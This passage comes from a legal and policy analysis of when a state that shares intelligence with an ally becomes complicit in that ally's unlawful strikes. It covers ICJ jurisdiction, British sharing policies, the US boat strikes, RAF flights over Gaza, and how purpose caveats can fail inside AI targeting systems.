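The rule is a serious problem for claims under Article 16, because the court would have to judge State B's strike before it could judge State A's help. The commission's commentary acknowledges that the rule "may well apply" to such claims. In 1995 the court relied on the rule when it declined to decide Portugal's claim that Australia had acted unlawfully by making a treaty with Indonesia over the seabed off East Timor. The court could not rule on Australia's conduct without first deciding whether Indonesia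 had been entitled to make the treaty, and Indonesia had not consented to the case.

An applicant could try to avoid the rule in several ways:

- It could rely on a duty that State A can breach without any prior breach by State B, such as a duty to refuse help where there is a substantial risk of violations. This would not work for the duty to prevent genocide, which a state breaches only if genocide takes place.
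- It could argue that State A and State B acted jointly. The rule did not stop Nauru's claim against Australia in 1992, because the court could decide whether Australia was responsible without first ruling on Britain or New Zealand.
- It could wait for a judgment against State B in another case, so that the court no longer had to decide whether the strike was unlawful. Portugal tried something similar with UN resolutions, but the court held that they did not settle the question.

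The UN General Assembly could also ask for an advisory opinion. This needs no state's consent, but the opinion would not bind State A or order compensation.

The European Court of Human Rights has been more willing to rule on the conduct of absent states. In its cases on the CIA's secret detention programme, it found that the CIA had tortured prisoners, although the United States was not a party. The limits on the court's jurisdiction are a bigger obstacle for victims of a distant air strike.

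### Nicaragua v Germany

Nicaragua sued Germany at the International Court of Justice on 1 March 2024, alleging that German military and political support for Israel breached the Genocide Convention and IHL. Nicaragua asked for an emergency order to stop military aid. Germany replied that the court could not judge Germany's conduct without first judging Israel's, and Israel was not a party to the case.

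On 30 April 2024 the court declined, by 15 votes to one, to issue an order. It noted that the value of German export licences for military goods to Israel had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. But it refused Germany's request to dismiss the case, and reminded all states of their obligations when they transfer arms to warring parties, to avoid the risk that those parties might use them to break the law.

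That reminder gives some support to a risk-based duty for arms transfers, though the court did not mention intelligence. The order did not settle jurisdiction or the merits, so the Monetary Gold question remained open. The court then gave Nicaragua until 21 July 2025 to file its written case and Germany until 21 July 2026 to respond. On that timetable, a final judgment was unlikely before 2027 and could come much later if the court ruled on Germany's objections first.

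### Proving a claim about an AI system

If a court did agree to hear a claim that State B's AI decision-support system had used data from State A to propose a family's house as a target, the applicant would need evidence on three points. The applicant would not need to explain the model's internal reasoning.

| What the applicant must prove | The most useful records | Who probably holds them |
|---|---|---|
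| State A's data contributed significantly to the strike | Source tags, search logs and the version of the software in use | State B or its software supplier |
| The strike was unlawful | What the officer saw, checked and could have checked | State B |
| State A had the required knowledge | Risk assessments, liaison reports and any test results it received | State A |

An English court cannot force the United States to hand over Maven's logs. It can order the British government to disclose documents, but ministers can object that disclosure would harm national security, particularly if the information came from an ally.

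In 2010 the Court of Appeal ordered the government to publish seven paragraphs summarising what the Americans had told Britain about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee who had sought British documents on the subject. The government had argued that intelligence belongs to the state that supplies it, and that publication would make the United States less willing to share. The court ruled against it largely because an American judge had already accepted Mohamed's account. Parliament responded by passing the Justice and Security Act 2013, which stops courts from ordering a British body to disclose sensitive intelligence merely so that someone can pursue a case against another wrongdoer.

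The Act also lets civil courts use a closed material procedure, in which the judge sees secret evidence that the claimant does not. A security-cleared special advocate represents the claimant's interests but, after seeing the evidence, generally cannot discuss it with the claimant. A judge allowed the procedure in *Sarkandi and Others, Regina (on The Application of) v Secretary of State* (2014), a sanctions case. The Al-Haq judges gave a short closed judgment as well as their public one. The procedure was not available in Khan's case in 2012, before the Act, and the government had argued that the case could not be tried without it.

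A closed procedure could let a court try a case like Khan's, but it is poorly suited to claims about AI. Suppose the secret logs show that the software linked a phone to a militant commander. The family knows that the commander had sold the phone to their son a month earlier, but does not know that the phone was the reason for the strike. The special advocate knows about the phone but cannot ask the family who was using it. If the family did not mention the sale before the advocate saw the logs, the court might never discover the mistake. The advocate would also need a security-cleared engineer to help work out whether the error came from State A's data or State B's software.

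The International Court of Justice can ask a state for documents but has no practical means of forcing it to produce them. In the Bosnian Genocide case, it declined to require Serbia to hand over uncensored records of its top defence council. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to produce naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the court did not hold the refusal against it. However, the court also held in that case that a victim state may rely more freely on inferences from the known facts when another state has exclusive control of the evidence. An applicant without the logs would probably need to rely on such inferences, drawn from the pattern of strikes, public warnings and whatever is known about the sharing arrangement.

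## Caveats, assurances and decisions to stop sharing

Courts rarely rule on such claims, so whether a contributing state stays within the law depends mainly on its own officials. Before sharing data, they can assess the risk, attach caveats (conditions on how the recipient may use the data or pass it on) and ask for assurances. Afterwards, they can monitor what the recipient does and stop sharing if it breaks its commitments. Each step can make an unlawful strike less likely, but it also leaves a record of what the officials knew.

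### What British officials must do before sharing

Two published British policies cover these steps. The broader one, the UK Government's *Overseas Security and Justice Assistance (OSJA) Human Rights Guidance* (2017), applies to help for foreign armed forces, police and intelligence services. Officials examine the other country's record, identify the risks of the proposed help and look for ways to reduce them. They then decide whether there is a "serious risk" that the help might directly or significantly contribute to a violation of human rights or IHL. "Serious" means only a "real possibility and not just theoretical or fanciful", which is a lower threshold than the word suggests. Officials must write down all the risks before considering safeguards, so they can't omit a risk because they expect to manage it. They must consult ministers if safeguards will not deal with a serious risk.

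The government has since been reviewing this policy. A coalition of campaign groups warned that the review might "rubber stamp" a deeply flawed approach, according to the legal charity Reprieve.

The other policy, the UK Government's *The Principles relating to the detention and interviewing of detainees overseas* (2019), sets two tests. If officials "know or believe" that sharing intelligence will result in unlawful killing or torture, they must not share it. If there is only a "real risk", they should not go ahead unless senior staff and lawyers conclude that the risk is not real, or reliable caveats or assurances reduce it far enough. If neither condition is met, ministers decide. The first test resembles Article 16's knowledge requirement, and the second resembles the lower, risk-based standard that Milanovic proposes for the right to life.

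The Principles have a large gap, however, because they are about detainees. They cover the risk that a partner will unlawfully kill someone instead of arresting them, but only if an arrest is in prospect. If Britain shares a phone's location for an air strike and nobody plans to detain its user, the Principles do not apply.

According to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, Britain has a separate rule under which it will make a "material contribution" to a partner's use of force only if a minister has authorised it and Britain is satisfied that the force has a legal basis and will comply with international law. This is stricter than Article 16 because it bars Britain from contributing when officials are unsure whether a strike will be lawful. Where no authorisation is in place, GCHQ requires recipients to ask before acting on its intelligence. It also identifies in advance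 the people a partner might try to kill, so that it has already considered the risk if a request arrives with ten minutes to answer.

When a recipient asks for permission, GCHQ learns about a particular strike before it happens, which is far more than most contributing states would learn. But the system may be too slow for AI-assisted targeting. If one in ten of the 340 daily targets in the Iran campaign had relied on British material, GCHQ would have received 34 requests a day, or one about every 42 minutes. The system also depends on recipients knowing which of their targets rely on GCHQ's material.

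Ministers have considerable discretion under the Principles. The foreign secretary received fewer than 100 submissions under them in the year to March 2021, and ministers typically reject fewer than 5 per cent, though they sometimes approve requests with conditions. The foreign secretary at the time told the committee that he had never authorised action with a real risk of torture unless assurances had reduced the risk. Later evidence showed that he had done so once, to pass on intelligence about a threat to life. In practice, when there is a real risk, the decision goes to a minister, who may still allow the sharing.

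### How safeguards change what State A knows

Milanovic explains that the legal value of a caveat or an assurance depends on the state of mind that the relevant rule requires. If the rule requires knowledge that misuse is practically certain, a safeguard helps State A by making misuse less likely than that. If the rule requires only awareness of a substantial risk, the safeguard has to reduce the risk much further, and State A must stop sharing if the risk remains substantial. Genuine safeguards can also be evidence that State A neither wanted the unlawful strike nor avoided finding out about it. Safeguards adopted only to hide State A's real purpose would not be such evidence, although a safeguard's failure does not prove that it was a sham.

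These measures have a drawback for State A, because asking for an assurance shows that it saw at least some risk. This might discourage a government from asking, but not asking would leave the risk as high as before and could look like wilful blindness.

The more readily a dishonest partner would give an assurance, the less it should reassure State A. Suppose State A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that State B will unlawfully use the locations State A sends it, and asks State B to promise that it won't. If State B would make the promise 95 per cent of the time when it meant to keep it and 80 per cent of the time when it did not, the promise should lower State A's estimate only to about 46 per cent. Suppose instead that State A has the right to inspect State B's strike records, so that State B would make a promise it did not mean to keep only 10 per cent of the time. The promise should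 then lower the estimate to about 10 per cent.

Under the Principles, British officials have to consider similar points: how clear the assurance is, who gave it, whether they can verify it, and whether the partner kept earlier ones. SIS, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told the committee that the officer handling a case must also record a judgement that the person making the promise "actually has the clout to deliver on it".

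The committee called assurances a "rather flimsy tool", though the agencies replied that partners face significant consequences for breaking them. In one redacted case, SIS was helping to build up a foreign unit under a written agreement. SIS identified a breach on 22 January 2021, told the foreign secretary on 27 January, and warned the partner that it might withdraw its support. The foreign secretary approved continued engagement on 2 February. The published account does not describe the breach, so outsiders cannot tell whether 11 days was long enough to resolve it.

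State A can use monitoring to check whether its safeguards are working. But monitoring can grow into involvement in the partner's targeting decisions, and Milanovic warns that a state that joins those decisions to reduce civilian casualties may end up assisting unlawful strikes or even carrying them out jointly.

### The boat strikes

The American strikes on suspected drug boats led several allies to restrict what they shared. For years Britain had helped locate such boats so that the US Coast Guard could stop them and arrest their crews. In September 2025 the US military began destroying boats with missiles, so information about a boat's location could now lead to its crew being killed.

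Citing unnamed sources, Bertrand (2025) reported for CNN in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats more than a month earlier because it did not want to be complicit. The British embassy in Washington did not respond to the report. According to Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*, US secretary of state Marco Rubio called the report "false" without giving a reason.

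The evidence for the other restrictions varies. Two members of Congress collected several of the public statements in a letter to the head of US intelligence, published by the House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2025).

| State | Reported restriction | What officials said publicly | What rests on unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats | No confirmation | The whole account |
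| Canada | Kept working with the Coast Guard but barred use of its intelligence in strikes | A defence spokesperson called the Coast Guard work "separate and distinct" from the strikes | The bar on using its intelligence |
| Netherlands | Shared less with the United States | The military intelligence chief said "sometimes we don't share things anymore", and the domestic intelligence chief spoke of human rights and politicisation | Any direct link to the boats, which neither quoted remark mentions |
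| Colombia | Suspended law-enforcement intelligence contacts with US agencies | President Gustavo Petro publicly ordered the suspension for "as long as missile attacks on boats in the Caribbean continue" | Nothing, though the order does not prove that every unit obeyed |

In 2026 Opinio Juris reported that all four countries had stopped sharing intelligence in connection with the strikes, which had by then killed at least 157 people. This goes further than what the Dutch and Canadian officials said publicly. Other states were still helping; the Dominican Republic, for example, confirmed that it had helped locate a speedboat during one of the strikes. The attacks were still going on in August 2026 (The Irish Times, *US military kills two people in attack on boat in Pacific*, 2026), but it is unclear whether all four restrictions were still in force by then.

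Britain's reported pause also covered only one kind of help, the sharing of boat locations. Overton (2026), in *UK military personnel served on US warships during Caribbean strikes*, used Ministry of Defence records to show that British personnel were aboard US Navy ships in the region during the campaign. This does not prove they helped with a strike, but a government that stops sharing locations should also check what its seconded staff are doing.

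### Whether assurances could have been enough

Milanovic, Michael Schmitt and Ryan Goodman argue in the Just Security article that states could avoid responsibility only by withholding intelligence that helps make the strikes possible. They write that assurances "are unlikely to adequately lower the legal risk". When they wrote, the United States had carried out about 20 strikes and announced that it would continue. A state that supplied a boat's location therefore knew that the United States was striking such boats and how useful the location would be.

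Their argument is persuasive for locations sent straight to the forces carrying out the strikes, but less so for Canada's reported approach. Milanovic accepts in his earlier article that an effective safeguard can lower the chance of misuse, so whether an assurance is enough depends on the facts. If Canada sent a boat's location only to a Coast Guard ship ready to board it, and American commanders promised not to attack the boat, misuse might be far from certain. If they broke that promise, Canada would soon find out, because the boat would be destroyed instead of boarded, and Canada would then have little reason to trust a second promise.

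The American government's main reply is that the strikes are lawful because the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels and its forces comply fully with the law of war. If that were correct, allies would not need assurances. Milanovic, Schmitt and Goodman reject the claim that there is an armed conflict because drug trafficking is not armed violence and the targeted groups do not appear to have organised armed forces. They acknowledge that the allies may have stopped sharing for policy reasons rather than on legal advice.

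Britain has taken a more general position that favours continued cooperation. In its *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee Report 'International Partnerships'* (2024), the UK Government said it "cannot be held responsible for the actions of other sovereign Governments" over which it has no control. This is broadly correct about the other government's own acts, but it does not answer a claim under Article 16, which concerns Britain's decision to help.

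### The RAF flights over Gaza

Britain relied on a purpose limit, similar to Canada's, when it flew surveillance aircraft over Gaza. It said the flights were unarmed, their purpose was to find hostages held by Hamas, and it controlled what it passed to Israel. David Lammy, then foreign secretary, said Britain was not helping Israel fight the war and that it would be wrong to do so, according to a Cyprus Mail article based on one in the Guardian.

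The charity Action on Armed Violence (AOAV) counted 606 RAF flights over or near Gaza between 3 December 2023 and 25 July 2025, about one a day. AOAV's *Britain’s Gaza spy flights may hold evidence of attacks on Palestinian civilians* adds 17 flights by American contractors, for a total of at least 623. The full number is probably higher, since Byline Times' *UK Government Flouted Own Rules* dates the last flight to 10 October 2025.

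Byline Times asked the Foreign Office in a freedom of information request for its OSJA assessments on Israel since 2023. The department replied that it held none, and that it also had no submissions to ministers, internal risk analyses or guidance on applying OSJA to intelligence sharing with Israel's security services.

This does not prove that nobody in the government assessed the risk. The Ministry of Defence ran the flights and may have made its own assessment, perhaps under the separate rule on contributing to a partner's use of force. Byline Times overstates the policy when it writes that any intelligence sharing between states should trigger an OSJA assessment. The policy covers security and justice assistance, and officials may have thought a search for hostages fell outside it.

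The reply is still a problem for the government. OSJA covers help that may lead foreign authorities to identify or detain people, and specifically mentions intelligence data. Departments should also send completed assessments to the relevant British embassy, which is part of the Foreign Office. The Foreign Office should therefore have had a copy of any OSJA assessment of the sharing that the Ministry of Defence had completed. Milanovic told Byline Times that the lack of paperwork was troubling and that there was always a risk Britain had been wilfully blind to what Israel was doing.

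The Ministry of Defence said that Britain "strictly controlled" what it passed on and gave Israel only information relating to hostage rescue. Even if that is true, the limit covers only the purpose for which Israel may use the data, not how it uses force. In June 2024 Israeli forces rescued four hostages from the Nuseirat refugee camp in an operation that reportedly killed 274 Palestinians. The UN human rights office said that aspects of the operation could amount to war crimes. AOAV counted 24 RAF flights towards Gaza in the two weeks before it. There is no public evidence that British intelligence contributed to the operation, but if it did, Britain might have assisted unlawful killings even though Israel used the data for the permitted purpose.

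AOAV also asks whether Britain ever told Israel that there were no hostages in a particular place, though it has no evidence that this happened. Such a report would relate to hostage rescue, but it could also remove a reason not to bomb a building.

### A purpose caveat in a fused database

State A might send State B a phone's location marked "for hostage rescue only". Such a caveat is easiest to follow when one analyst sends the message to another, who reads the condition and obeys it. In an AI decision-support system, the caveat can fail even if everyone at State B wants to comply.

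1. State B's platform stores the location and the caveat. If it records the caveat as ordinary text, software that looks for a coded restriction may miss it.
2. The software links the phone to a car, and the car to a house. This creates a new record for the house, and the caveat stays on the record for the phone.
3. The system gives the house a score based partly on the phone. The score is just a number, with no caveat attached.
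4. The score leads an analyst to send a drone. State B owns the drone footage, so it has no foreign restrictions.
5. An officer sees the house, the score and the footage, and approves a strike without knowing that State A's data had any part in it.

Engineers can fix much of this by making the software copy each caveat to every record and score derived from the data, but that may restrict too much. Suppose the record for a house draws on 12 items, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of carrying a caveat against use in strikes. About 72 per cent of such records would carry at least one caveat. Officers who found most of their targets blocked would be under pressure to override the restriction.

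The fourth step is harder to fix. State B could remove State A's data from the score after the drone arrived, but that data would still be the reason State B sent the drone. A caveat would have to forbid using the data to guide further searches as well as in the final decision. State B might refuse, because guiding further searches is one of the main uses of intelligence.

Caveats on onward transfer have a similar weakness. State B can easily withhold the original message from State C, but it may share a target list or a trained model without realising that the list or model depends on State A's data.

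An assurance that officers will check every target against a second source works better than a caveat because it does not depend on how the software treats labels. State A should seek this assurance from a commander who can enforce it, and ask an engineer whether the platform works as the commander believes. If State A already knows that the platform discards its caveats, adding one does little to lower the risk, and relying on it as the only safeguard could look like a sham.

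### Terms for data that enters an AI system

State A could ask for more specific terms, which the table compares with public examples. Allies keep most of their agreements secret, so some may already include similar terms.

| Possible term | What it would do | What exists, and what is only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| No use in training | Keep the data out of models | British law requires safeguards for the destruction of some shared material; a specific ban on training is a proposal |
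| Source tags that stay with the data | Let State B see which targets rely on State A's data and ask permission | Tagging software exists; a duty to carry tags into scores and new records is a proposal |
| Access to test results | Tell State A how often the system fails, and where | A proposal |
| Reports of errors | Alert State A to a fault that could affect other targets | OSJA suggests reporting alleged violations, and Israel agreed to report privacy breaches to the NSA; reporting targeting errors is a proposal |
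| Audit logs | Show what the software proposed and what the officer checked | OSJA suggests them for data that identifies people; access to an ally's targeting logs is a proposal |

The case for a training ban is strong because existing British law supports one. When British agencies share data obtained under an Investigatory Powers Act warrant, they must ensure that the recipient applies safeguards they consider appropriate, including destroying the data when there are no longer relevant grounds for keeping it. Once a model has been trained on the data, destroying the copies no longer achieves the purpose of this safeguard. However, State A would find it hard to detect a breach of the ban unless State B let it inspect the training records.

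OSJA also suggests building limits into software supplied to a partner, for example by locking some functions until staff complete human rights training. State A could adapt this by giving State B a search tool that records every query, rather than a copy of the database. State B could still write down the results and use them elsewhere, but State A would at least know what State B had searched for.

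Receiving test results and error reports puts State A in a more demanding legal position. If State B reports that its software confuses relatives who share a phone, State A can no longer claim ignorance of the fault. State A's lawyers may therefore hesitate to ask for this information. A sensible agreement would specify in advance how State A responds to reported errors. For instance, State A could stop sending phone locations after two errors with the same cause and resume once State B has repaired the software.

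Access to logs would be valuable even if State A could review only a small sample. If a fault affects 10 per cent of the strikes that use State A's data, a random sample of 30 of those strikes would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one affected strike. The reviewer would still have to recognise the fault, and State B would have to let State A choose the sample.

The greatest obstacle is a lack of bargaining power. An ally that depends on the United States for most of its intelligence may be unable to insist on seeing Maven's test results. It can more easily attach conditions to data that the United States cannot get elsewhere.

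### What stopping would cost

Suspending sharing is the most reliable safeguard for new data, but State B still has the data it already received. State A would have to ask State B to delete old locations and retrain any models that used them.

If State A stops sharing, it may also lose warnings about threats to its own people, because State B may share less in response. Britain faced this possibility in September 2026 during a dispute with Israel over sanctions. Harding (2026), in *UK confident Israel intelligence sharing to continue despite 'damaging' sanctions backlash*, reported that the foreign secretary rejected warnings that a rupture could leave Britain more exposed to Iran. Restrictions can hurt the recipient too. The two members of Congress who wrote about the boat strikes warned that the United States would be less safe if its partners became less willing to cooperate.

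If State A stops sending locations, civilians may also suffer, because State B might attack with older or weaker intelligence. The Lieber Institute cites a 2022 Pentagon plan, according to which poor information sharing between allies can increase the risk of civilian harm. But better data reduces that risk only if State B uses it to avoid civilians, and can increase it if State B's policy accepts excessive civilian deaths.

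Governments often argue that they can influence an ally only if they keep cooperating with it. Milanovic cautions that apparent violations continued in Yemen although the United States and Britain trained Saudi forces in the law of war during the conflict. Suspending cooperation does not guarantee results either, since the boat strikes continued after the reported restrictions. State A can test its claim to influence by looking for changes State B made at its request, such as a repaired fault or an additional check. If it finds none after a year, influence is a weak reason to continue cooperating.

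Even a real benefit may not legally justify sharing the data. Milanovic thinks that complicity rules leave little or no room to balance a serious violation against the good that cooperation might do. In his view, a state could never offset a direct risk of assisting such a violation with a speculative claim that the alliance will save more lives in the long run. He draws on the European Court of Human Rights, which bans states from sending people to places where they risk being tortured, even if those people are dangerous.

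Other judges have left more room for balancing. Canada's Supreme Court has allowed for the possibility that exceptional circumstances could justify removing a person despite a risk of torture. In a 2020 case about giving the United States data that could expose a man to the death penalty, two judges of the UK Supreme Court suggested that urgent sharing to save lives might be lawful. Their remarks were not part of the ruling and did not concern air strikes. The ILC Articles also excuse some breaches for distress or necessity, but only under very strict conditions.

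State A can often avoid this choice by stopping only some of its sharing. If it learns that a bomber is about to attack a market, it can tell State B to evacuate the market without revealing where the bomber lives. It can also keep sending the locations of schools and hospitals so that State B's planners avoid them. Even that data needs a purpose caveat, because software could compare a list of hospitals with phone records to find out where wounded fighters are being treated.
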